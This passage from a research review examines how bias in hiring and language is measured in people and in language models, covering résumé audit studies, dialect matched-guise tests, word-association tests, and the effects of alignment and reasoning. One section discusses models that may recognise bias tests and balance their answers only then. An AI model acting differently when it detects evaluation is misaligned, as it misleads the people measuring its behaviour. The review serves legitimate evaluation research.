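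Answers to separate questions about the same person can also show bias in different directions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 résumés that differed only in name or pronouns. They asked in separate conversations how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models were 14 percent more likely to hire women and generally rated them as better qualified, but most offered women less money. The overall pay gap was small, at under 3 cents on the dollar, but asking only about hiring would have missed it.

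### Which format reveals more

When people judge candidates who differ on a clear and relevant measure, joint evaluation reduces bias more than separate evaluation does. Joint evaluation is also a sensitive way to detect bias when the candidates are equally good. Separate evaluation is more likely to reveal the stereotypes that evaluators rely on when they lack information.

For models, a forced choice between otherwise identical candidates is the most sensitive test of which group a model prefers, as long as the researcher swaps the order. Judging candidates separately is better for measuring how large the preference is and whether the model would reject one candidate or approve both, but it can miss small preferences if the model approves nearly everyone or uses only a few scores. The results from GPT-4 suggest that comparison can increase the average bias, but they come from profiles that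 GPT-4 wrote itself. Joint evaluation seems to have helped the employers in the arithmetic task focus on merit, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps models do so.

An experiment could test this by giving the same models pairs of résumés with swapped names. In some pairs the candidates would be equally strong, and in others one would be clearly better. The models would judge every résumé alone and every pair together. If comparison helps them as it helped people, they should choose the weaker candidate less often in the pairs than their separate scores imply. If it only magnifies slight preferences, the names should have a large effect on choices between equally strong candidates and little effect on choices where one candidate is clearly better.

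Many employers first screen applicants one at a time and then compare the finalists, so they need results from both formats. If a biased score eliminates an applicant during screening, a careful comparison of the finalists can't help that applicant.

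## Paired tests with identical applications or messages

In a paired test, researchers compare how employers respond to applications that are identical except for the name, such as Anna or Mark. This shows whether employers as a group treat the two names differently, which a single employer can't learn from rejecting Anna. Researchers can also vary the dialect of otherwise identical messages.

### Callbacks for Emily and Lakisha

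In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 fictitious résumés. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received four résumés, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a name typical of White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. They counted how often employers got in touch to arrange an interview.

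The four résumés sent to each employer differed, because identical ones would have exposed the experiment. But the names were assigned at random, so across all employers the White and Black applicants were equally qualified on average.

| Résumés | Callbacks, White names | Callbacks, Black names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |
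| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |

Applicants with White names got 50 percent more callbacks, or about one for every 10 résumés instead of one for every 15. A White name helped as much as eight extra years of experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that better credentials help Black applicants less. The evidence is weak, because the racial gap in callbacks was only 1.8 percentage points larger for stronger résumés, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.3 to 4.8. Still, there is no sign that a stronger résumé gave Black applicants the protection that the theory of aversive racism might suggest. But callback rates were near 10 percent, so even the stronger applicants were hardly obvious choices.

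Individual employers' responses are much weaker evidence of bias. Employers called nobody back in 83 percent of cases, favoured the White applicants in 8.4 percent and favoured the Black applicants in 3.5 percent. An employer who called back only a White applicant may simply have preferred that résumé. Callbacks are also only the first step in hiring, so the experiment cannot show who would have got the job or at what salary.

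### Differences between companies

Researchers have to test the same employers repeatedly to find out which ones discriminate. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart, with one Black and one White name in each pair.

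Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap is about 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names, compared with 50 percent in the earlier experiment. This doesn't show that discrimination has declined, because these companies contacted a far larger share of applicants overall, which makes the same percentage-point gap proportionally smaller. Very large companies may also discriminate less than others.

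The racial gap also varied widely across companies. After Kline and colleagues adjusted for chance, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The 20 percent of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. According to BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a University of Chicago research brief on later work by the same economists, companies with the worst grade favour White applicants by 24 percent on average and those with the best grade by 3 percent.

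The gender gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others, including clothing shops, favoured women, so the average gap was close to zero and hid these differences.

Even with this many applications, the researchers could identify only some of the companies that discriminate. With 1,000 applications to one company, chance alone can easily shift the racial gap by two points, as much as the average gap. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 of the companies discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of them.

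Region made little difference, while industry explained about half of the variation between companies. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. Central control over hiring may reduce discrimination, but hiring practices were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the companies could explain the smaller gaps.

### Race or social class

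A name can also suggest an applicant's class. Among girls born in Massachusetts, 91.7 percent of those with the White names from the 2004 experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0 percent of those with the Black names. The figures for all White and Black girls born there were 83.9 and 70.2 percent, so the difference was larger for the chosen names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that if employers were reacting to class, they should also have preferred the higher-class names within each race, but they did not. Applications under the name Aisha got callbacks 2.2 percent of the time and those under Latonya 9.1 percent, although 77 percent of Aishas had mothers who had finished high school and only 31 percent of Latonyas did. Names associated with better-educated mothers got slightly fewer callbacks in all four combinations of race and sex, but none of these correlations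 was reliable.

This is only moderate evidence against the class explanation. Each group had nine names, with about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male one. The data also contain no Black and White names of equal class to compare. Among the Black names, Rasheed had the best-educated mothers, at 77.3 percent, which is still below the lowest White name, Carrie, at 80.7 percent.

Kline and colleagues provide a better check, with about 1,100 applications for each first name. They found no reliable differences in contact rates between names of the same race and sex. If employers still assume that anyone with a Black-sounding name comes from a poor family, they are stereotyping by race, and the applicant still loses the interview.

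### One speaker in two languages

The way people speak can also suggest which group they belong to, but two speakers differ in many ways besides language. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues solved this problem with the matched-guise method, in which listeners rate the same speaker twice without knowing it.

*Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (Preston, 1963) describes an experiment in which four bilingual men each recorded the same passage in English and in French. Students in Montreal, some English Canadian and some French Canadian, rated every voice on six-point scales for traits such as intelligence and dependability. The score was the difference between a man's two ratings, so a 5 for intelligence in English and a 2 in French gave +3. This is a relative measure, although the listeners thought they were rating separate people.

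Both groups of students, including the French Canadians, rated the English versions more favourably than the French ones. The ratings were largely unrelated to the attitudes the students reported. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the students shared a stereotype common throughout the community.

Class was also a problem here, because all four men spoke middle-class English, but one spoke lower-class rural French and another spoke Parisian French. Preston repeated the experiment with four men and four women who used middle-class or educated speech in both languages. The results were less uniform. English Canadian students tended to prefer the women in French and the men in English. French Canadian students mostly rated Canadian French below English but European French above it.

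Preston also found reliable differences between speakers almost twice as often as between languages, so four or even eight voices are too few to represent a language. Written messages solve this problem because researchers can collect thousands of them and no voice affects the ratings.

### Dialect and the next word

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched-guise method to language models. The study used texts in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and in Standardized American English. Its main dataset contains 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "be" to "am".

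The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The model never saw both versions in one prompt, and no prompt mentioned race. For an adjective x, the score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(x after dialect text i) / P(x after standard text i)]

where n is the number of pairs. Suppose that the probability of "lazy" is 0.003 after the dialect version of the tweet about dreams and 0.002 after the standard version. (These figures are invented.) The ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. If the next pair produces equal probabilities, its logarithm is 0, and the average over the two pairs is about 0.2. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect.

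The score is relative, so it can be high even if the model would rarely call the speaker lazy. In this example, "lazy" is very unlikely after either version, but the method can detect a small change in its probability that would almost never show up in the model's written answers.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which people picked the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. To compare explicit and implicit bias, the researchers also ran prompts that named people as Black or White instead of quoting a text. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives the five adjectives that each model linked most strongly with Black people or with the dialect:

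| Model | When the prompt named race | When the prompt quoted dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

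For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every adjective was positive when the prompt named race and negative when it quoted the dialect. GPT-2's associations were mostly negative in both cases. Larger models tended to show weaker stereotypes when the prompt named race, but stronger ones when it quoted the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues describe the dialect stereotypes as more negative than any about African Americans that researchers have recorded in people. In 1933, people's top five stereotypes were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". This comparison is shaky because people described Black Americans without having to contrast them with anyone, while the models' scores include only what distinguishes the dialect from standard English. Any trait that a model links equally with both gets a score of zero. The contrast between the models' results for race prompts and dialect prompts is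 more convincing, because the researchers scored both in the same way.

### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5 percent less likely to follow a dialect text than a standard one. Jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist had the weakest links with the dialect, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian were among those with the strongest. Among the 65 occupations with prestige ratings, less prestigious jobs tended to have stronger links, and the strength of the link accounted for 19 percent of the variation in prestige.

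In two further experiments, the models decided criminal cases in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The texts were the same as before and were unrelated to any crime.

| Decision | Dialect text | Standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Convict someone accused of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a murderer to death instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The gap in convictions appeared in all four models that could do the task. The gap in death sentences appeared in four of the five models, all except T5.

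Hofmann and colleagues inferred these verdicts from word probabilities rather than having the models write them out. They compared the probabilities of two words, such as "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for each word's probability without any text, and counted the likelier one as the decision. Because this is a forced choice, a tiny change in probability can turn an acquittal into a conviction. The percentages show that dialect can change a decision when the model has no other information. They are weak evidence of how much dialect would matter in a case with witnesses and forensic evidence, which the researchers left out to isolate the effect of dialect.

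### Race, education or careless writing

A reader may take the dialect tweet for casual or careless writing, or guess that its author has little education. A model could make the same inferences without linking the dialect to race. The standard texts in the matched pairs may also look more careful because paid workers wrote them as translations.

Hofmann and colleagues also used 2,000 original tweets in each variety, with no translations. They got similar results overall, which is a good answer to the second part of this objection. Those tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, but each matched pair has the same topic, so neither translation nor topic can easily explain both sets of results.

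To test whether the models were reacting to any dialect or any departure from standard English, the researchers tried Appalachian English and texts with artificial errors. They report that neither kind of reaction adequately explained the stereotypes. They also examined eight features of African American English separately. Each produced stereotypes, though to very different degrees, and texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes.

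These checks make it unlikely that a general dislike of non-standard writing explains the gap, but they do not fully separate race from education. Some of the features, such as "ain't" and "-in" for "-ing", are also common in the casual speech of many White Americans. The use of "be" for habitual actions is more distinctive of African American English, so its effect is better evidence of a link with race. A direct test would state the same education for the writer in both versions, such as a law degree. If the gap then disappeared, assumptions about education would probably explain it.

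The explanation affects whether "covert racism", the researchers' term, is the right name for the bias, but it matters less to the applicant. If a screening program marks down everyone who writes in this dialect, Black applicants who use it will lose jobs whatever the model has inferred about them.

### Tests on newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 matched pairs with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. They asked each model to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, rather than measuring the probabilities of adjectives. When shown one tweet at a time, all three models rated the standard versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Nearly all the differences were reliable, so the basic finding held with different models and a different method. However,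 none of the three is among the leading models of late 2026.

The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for "articulation" but below 0.2 in every model for "determination". This gives some support to the objection about education and careless writing, because articulation is mainly a quality of the text and determination a quality of the person. The prompts also asked about the tweet rather than its author, which may have encouraged the models to judge the writing.

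The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured in standard deviations, rose by 52 percent. More consistent ratings alone could raise that figure, but the average difference in rating points also grew. However, other Llama models did not consistently show more bias side by side, so the paper's title is too general.

Kondapally and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt stated each tweet's dialect. With side-by-side ratings, this increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. Similarly, Bui and colleagues found more bias when a prompt described someone as a speaker of a German dialect than when it only showed the person's writing. Kondapally and colleagues present their result as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, but the Kondapally prompts named a dialect, while the Hofmann prompts named Black people.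 A model may have learned to avoid negative words about Black people but not about a dialect.

Even the positive associations with race may not be universal. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used the same probing method, found that all the models it tested had unfavourable associations with African Americans when the prompt named race.

Favourable words can also carry a stereotype. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that texts by Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini contained stereotypes about how African Americans grow up, but in an extremely positive tone. A favourability score would miss these stereotypes. It likewise counts "musical" in GPT-3.5's favour, although this has been one of people's main stereotypes of Black Americans since 1933.

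## How alignment training and reasoning change the measured bias

Suppose a language model used to give Ben all the office words in the word association test and now splits them evenly between Ben and Julia. Its associations may have weakened, or they may remain but no longer determine its answers, much as Devine's low-prejudice students knew stereotypes but rejected them. The model may instead recognise the prompt as a bias test and balance its answers only for that reason. The score falls to zero in all three cases, but in the third there is little reason to expect the model to treat real applicants more fairly.

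Alignment training could have any of these effects. The dialect experiments suggest that its influence depends heavily on how explicitly a prompt mentions race, since GPT-4 chose favourable adjectives when the prompt named Black people and unfavourable ones when it only quoted African American English.

### Alignment and the word "black"

The most direct way to study the effect of alignment is to test the same model before and after it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did this with Meta's Llama 3 70B. The implicit prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with good and bad words, words for guilt and innocence, or objects such as a revolver and a wallet. The explicit prompts asked how much it agreed with such a pairing.

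| Response | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with linking "black" to negative items | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Paired "black" with negative items | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated explicit bias but raised the implicit score. Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model reads "black" as a colour when the context is ambiguous, so the prompt does not trigger what the model has learned about avoiding racism. The aligned model linked Black names with negative items 38.5 percent of the time when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. When they made clear that the words were colours, it linked "black" with negative items 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as with no clarification.

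They then recorded the internal activity of a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, at the word "black" or "white" in a pairing prompt. They inserted this activity into another prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. If "colour" became more likely, the model had probably processed the word as a colour. The score was the change in the probability of "colour" minus the change in the probability of "race". The aligned model scored 0.188, nearly identical to the 0.189 for prompts that were openly about colour. Names scored −0.345, so the model could represent race when the prompt made it clear. The version without alignment scored −0.022, close to neutral.

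To test whether this causes the high scores, Sun and colleagues inserted activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the pairing prompts. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Further training on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races reduced it to 42.4 percent. The training worked best in the model's early layers and also reduced explicit bias. But some of the examples described discrimination at work, so the model may have learned to look out for racism as well as to notice race. Inserting the activity tests the theory more cleanly, and it left most of the biased pairings in place.

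The experiments are good evidence that alignment changed how the model interprets an ambiguous word. They are weaker evidence that alignment increased bias against Black people, because a model that interprets "black" as a colour is not judging people, and the bias disappeared when the test used names. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that users will read, but an association that meets it does not show how the model would treat a Black applicant.

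Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, which could raise the score by itself. The unaligned model's figures of 49.6 and 64.1 percent are not far from what haphazard answers would produce. The smaller aligned model, which the researchers used for the experiments that inserted internal activity, still agreed with 61.1 percent of the explicit statements, so it did not show the contrast between fair direct answers and biased pairings that the theory is meant to explain.

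### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word association test to models with and without reasoning. They used 15 of the original 21 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times per model and condition. As before, a score of 0 is neutral and 1 is fully stereotyped.

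| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The reductions for GPT and Claude are far too large to be due to chance, while the other two differences are not reliable. However, the first row compares two separate OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. Their averages also don't match those implied by the results for individual stereotypes, about 0.59 and 0.19, although the proportional drop is similar.

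Llama has no built-in reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. But the same prompt told the model not to include additional text, which left it no room to write out steps. Its unchanged score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Gemini's result is better evidence that reasoning does not always help.

The effect also varied by topic:

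| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | Gemini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, home and career | 0.99 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| "Black" and "white", guilt | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skin tone, good and bad words | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gender, power | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
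| Age, good and bad words | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Weight, good and bad words | −0.22 | 0.19 | −0.13 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.33 |

Apsel and Jones suggest that skin tone scores stayed high because "light" and "dark" have strong meanings unrelated to people, whereas stereotypes about race and crime are widely known to be harmful. This fits the idea that models correct a bias only when they recognise the topic. Apsel and Jones offer the same explanation for the lack of an overall effect for weight, since "fat" and "thin" often describe things. But the overall figure combines large changes in opposite directions. Claude with reasoning gave many more of the pleasant words to "fat", while o3 leaned slightly toward "thin".

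Negative scores like these also make the overall improvement look larger than it is, because they cancel out positive ones. If we ignore the sign of Claude's average score for each stereotype, reasoning lowers the overall figure from about 0.61 to 0.32, a drop of about 47 percent, compared with 69 percent in the published averages.

Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken associations in general. People are worse at judging whether letter strings fit a hidden pattern when they have to explain their judgements, and earlier research found that reasoning also impairs models on such tasks. If implicit bias comes from the same kind of pattern learning, reasoning should disrupt it too.

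To check whether reasoning suppresses associations in general, Apsel and Jones ran a control test without social groups. The word "cause" is neutral by itself but often appears near words such as "damage", while "restore" tends to appear near words such as "peace". The models had to pair words like these with clearly good or bad ones, such as "joy" and "greed". The models showed the expected associations, and reasoning did not reduce them for any model, so it does not seem to suppress associations in general. Apsel and Jones think reasoning gives models a chance to apply values from alignment training, which covers social stereotypes but not associations like those of "cause". The values might shape the answer from the start, or the model might arrive at a stereotyped answer and then correct it.

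This explanation is plausible, but the control doesn't rule out an important alternative, which is that the model recognised bias tests and balanced its answers to them. Such a model would also leave its answers for "cause" and "restore" unchanged. The reasoning text could help distinguish the two explanations, and Apsel and Jones recommend analysing it in future work.

Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the word association test to 24 health care topics, such as whether models link Black patients with "non-compliant". DeepSeek's standard model had an average bias score of 0.47, and its reasoning model 0.32. According to the abstract, reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. But with about 1,200 prompts per model, the gap on these topics is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less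 clear whether reasoning caused the gap, because the two models also differ in their training.

Jia and colleagues found that the reasoning often justified the stereotype, for example with the claim that a group of patients had historically been less compliant. Reasoning can give a model a chance to correct a biased answer, but it can also supply an acceptable-sounding justification, like the preference for education or experience in the construction job study.

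### Counting reasoning tokens

The word association test lacks response times, but the length of a model's reasoning may also serve as a substitute for them. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model used before it answered.

In the career version, the prompt lists men's and women's names along with words for career and family, then gives a rule. The compatible rule is to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, and the incompatible rule is the reverse. The model then categorises one name, such as Steve. If it writes more reasoning under the incompatible rule, Lee and Lai interpret the difference as the counterpart of a slow response on the IAT.

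One study ran ten tests in 20 wordings on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more reasoning tokens on average under incompatible rules, and its effects were reliable on nine of the ten tests, at 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 had smaller effects, from 0.12 to 0.72, on eight tests. Two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B, also used more tokens under most of the incompatible rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens under incompatible rules in the tests of flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and age, but fewer in those of race and gender.

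The analogy between reasoning length and response time on the IAT assumes that a model reasons longer because going against an association is harder. But a model may also write more because it is checking an unusual instruction or discussing whether the task is offensive. People taking the IAT have to respond as fast as they can, while the models had no such limit, and reasoning is the part of their output that most resembles deliberate thought. Lee and Lai acknowledge this difference and suggest repeating the test with a strict token limit.

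The token test and the word association test can also give conflicting results for the same model. If a model starts with a stereotyped answer and corrects it at length, its final answer looks fair but its token count suggests bias. Long reasoning could therefore indicate a strong association, a successful correction or both.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Lee and Lai excluded them from the main analysis because they were much longer than ordinary answers. About 85 percent of o3-mini's refusals came under incompatible rules, which contradicted a stereotype, while 84 percent of Claude's came under compatible rules, which followed one.

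### Model size and generation

If developers were steadily removing these associations, newer models should score lower. The 2024 study of more than 50 models by Kumar and colleagues found no such trend. These are its word association results for Meta's Llama models, by number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training:

| Generation | 7 or 8 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
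|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38.9% | 61.7% | 71.6% | |
| Llama 3 | 72.8% | | 89.5% | |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.7% | | 89.5% | 76.5% |

Scores generally rose with model size, except in the largest model. They rose from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but fell or stayed level after that. OpenAI's models were also uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 98 percent, an early 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 28 percent and GPT-4o scored 67 percent. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 29 percent, but o1-mini scored 60 percent.

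These percentages exaggerate small differences because the scoring keeps only the direction of each answer. If a model places four of the seven words on each side in line with the stereotype, the original formula gives 0.14, but this scoring counts the answer as fully biased. The prompt also told every model to think step by step, so the results are not a clean baseline for models without reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more biased because developers train them on text written by older ones, but they did not test this.

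More recent results also show no simple relation between model size and bias. In the medical tests, Alibaba's Qwen3 models averaged 0.22 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.37 to 0.38 with 4 to 8 billion, and 0.34 with 32 billion. Jia and colleagues think the smallest model may score low because it has learned the stereotypes poorly.

Recent models can still get very high bias scores. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, November 2026) tested associations with Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and borrows from languages such as Sranan and English. Models had to assign Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to two names, one of which suggested a migration background. With little or no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, GPT-5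 mini scored 0.55 and Qwen3 30B scored 0.05. Size was again a poor predictor of the score, since Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.48 with 12 billion parameters and 0.41 with 27 billion.

A high score can reflect accurate knowledge about language, so these scores are not good evidence of prejudice. Straattaal did develop among people with migration backgrounds, and the Dutch participants made the same association. The models also made the association when asked directly. Their scores correlated 0.58 with their direct ratings of who speaks Straattaal, compared with 0.19 for people, although the figure for models comes from only seven models under three sets of instructions.

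When the prompts named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds, the models' scores rose by an average of 0.36. But in the experiments on "black" and "white", making race obvious lowered the score. This may be because alignment training discourages models from linking Black people with crime or unpleasantness, but not from linking a variety of Dutch with the people who speak it.

The gap between explicit and implicit bias also differs between models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a group with questions that only hint at it through typical characteristics. When the questions lacked the information needed to answer them, all eight open models tested were more biased with hints than with names. Each of the three closed models scored nearly the same on both versions. This could reflect better alignment, greater ability or something else about those models.

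Reasoning may also have affected the results on the version of the IAT with right answers. Cohen and Kincaid used default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering but Claude Sonnet 4 does not. Only Claude showed a large effect. The differences between the models may therefore be partly due to their settings, which researchers could check by turning on Claude's reasoning.

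### Asking "could you be wrong?"

People often make better estimates after considering why their first answer might be wrong. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried the same idea on ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. In a word association prompt, ChatGPT gave all seven home and family words to Sara and all seven career words to John, for a score of 1. Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?"

ChatGPT replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes, which might not be what the user wanted. It offered to revise the list if the user had another basis in mind, but did not produce a new one, so the score would still be 1. Hills repeated each conversation more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

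Strikingly, ChatGPT brought up stereotypes when the question did not mention them. The reply is useful to someone who reads it, but it would not help a hiring program that passes only the first answer to an employer. It is also weak evidence of why ChatGPT answered as it did, since a model can write a plausible explanation of an answer without access to its cause. Researchers should ask for a second list and score it. They should also put the question to models that have just given a balanced list, to see whether their replies describe that list as biased too.

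Other prompts do change the answers. In the medical tests, an instruction to be fair and impartial lowered GPT-4o's average bias score by 0.26. When GPT-4o reviewed DeepSeek-V3's word pairings for bias and corrected them, the average fell by 0.47. That drop is about as large as the standard DeepSeek model's average in the main experiment. But bias fell in only three quarters of the topics, so some of the remaining biases probably cancelled out. Both methods also reveal to the model what the researcher is looking for, so although they show that models can give balanced answers on request, they don't show how models behave unprompted.

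### When a model recognises the test

The clearest evidence that models recognise these tests comes from the reasoning that Lee and Lai collected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned "IAT" 1,672 times, or about 16 times per 100 prompts answered. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it seven times, and the two small open models never did. A statistical topic analysis found reasoning about bias in 88 percent of Claude's text and less than 4 percent of the other models'. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning, so that model may have recognised the test without any visible sign.

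Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the test more often under incompatible rules, but for race and gender it wrote more under compatible ones, so recognizing the test does not easily explain its reversed results. Caution about stereotypes may affect length more than recognition does, since a rule that links men with careers gives a cautious model more to discuss. The model dates from early 2025, and there appear to be no similar counts for the leading models of late 2026. The prompts and word lists have been public since 2024, so newer models have had more opportunity to learn the tests.

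If a model balances its answers only when it recognises a test, its average score is misleading. Suppose a model would normally score 0.8, but in three quarters of the runs it recognises the test and splits the words evenly, which scores 0. Its average is 0.2, the same as that of a weakly biased model that never recognises the test. The 0.8 would be the better guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test.

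A model that recognises the test could also overcorrect and score below zero. Claude Opus 4.1's score on gender and power fell from 0.70 to −0.25 with reasoning, which fits this explanation but equally fits a sincere attempt to avoid a stereotype. A model that recognises a word association test may also make the opposite error and supply the conventional associations because it concludes that the user wants them.

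Researchers can look for these effects by reading the reasoning, where it is available, and comparing runs that mention bias with runs that do not. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to make the test harder to recognise by writing new word lists, hiding the group names among unrelated ones, or placing the choice inside a routine office task. If reasoning lowers scores on these versions as much as on the published test, recognition is an unlikely explanation. If it lowers scores only on the published test, the drop mostly reflects recognition.

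## Whether test scores predict discriminatory decisions by models

An employer can use a word association score as a warning about a model only if higher scores go with more biased decisions in tests, biased test decisions go with biased decisions in real products, and those decisions harm people. Most of the research concerns the first condition, where both the score and the decision come from a test.

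### Word pairings and decisions in one prompt

To find out whether the word association test predicts decisions, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both of their tests in a single prompt. The model paired the words, wrote the two profiles and then assigned the roles, so each decision came with a word association score from the same conversation. The researchers analysed 617 such answers with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with a predictor. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The result was

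log(odds of a biased decision) = 0.457 + 0.986 × score

An increase of 1 in the score therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.986, or about 2.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.12 to 3.38. The article describes this as an increase in the "chance" of a biased decision, but the chance rises much less than the odds:

| Word association score | Odds of a biased decision | Chance of a biased decision |
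|---|---|---|
| −1 (reverses the stereotype) | 0.59 | 37% |
| 0 (neutral) | 1.58 | 61% |
| 1 (follows the stereotype) | 4.23 | 81% |

The score is little help in predicting a single decision. By this equation, a biased decision is more likely than not whenever the score is above −0.46, so the best guess is nearly always that the decision will be biased. The correlation between score and decision was 0.35 across prompts. After averaging within each of the 21 stereotypes, it was 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.84. Scores from OpenAI's embeddings had weaker correlations with decisions, at 0.19 across prompts and 0.47 across stereotypes.

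The larger problem is that the word list and the decision share a prompt. A language model writes each word using everything earlier in the conversation. If GPT-4 has already written "Julia" after "wedding" and "Ben" after "office" when it assigns the workshops, its decision may simply stay consistent with that list.

Bai and colleagues combined the tests in each conversation because they wanted to treat it like a person who takes both. But all 617 conversations were with one model, GPT-4, whose answers vary at random, rather than with 617 different people. If GPT-4 paired the words in one conversation and assigned the workshops in another, an unusually stereotyped list in the first could not affect the second. Within a stereotype, any link between the two answers must come from the shared conversation or from the specific names and words that both tasks used.

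The word list may have influenced the decisions. The fit statistics in the supplement by Bai and colleagues imply that about 70 percent of the decisions in the combined prompts were biased, compared with 60 percent when GPT-4 took the decision test on its own. This is weak evidence because the mix of scenarios may have differed.

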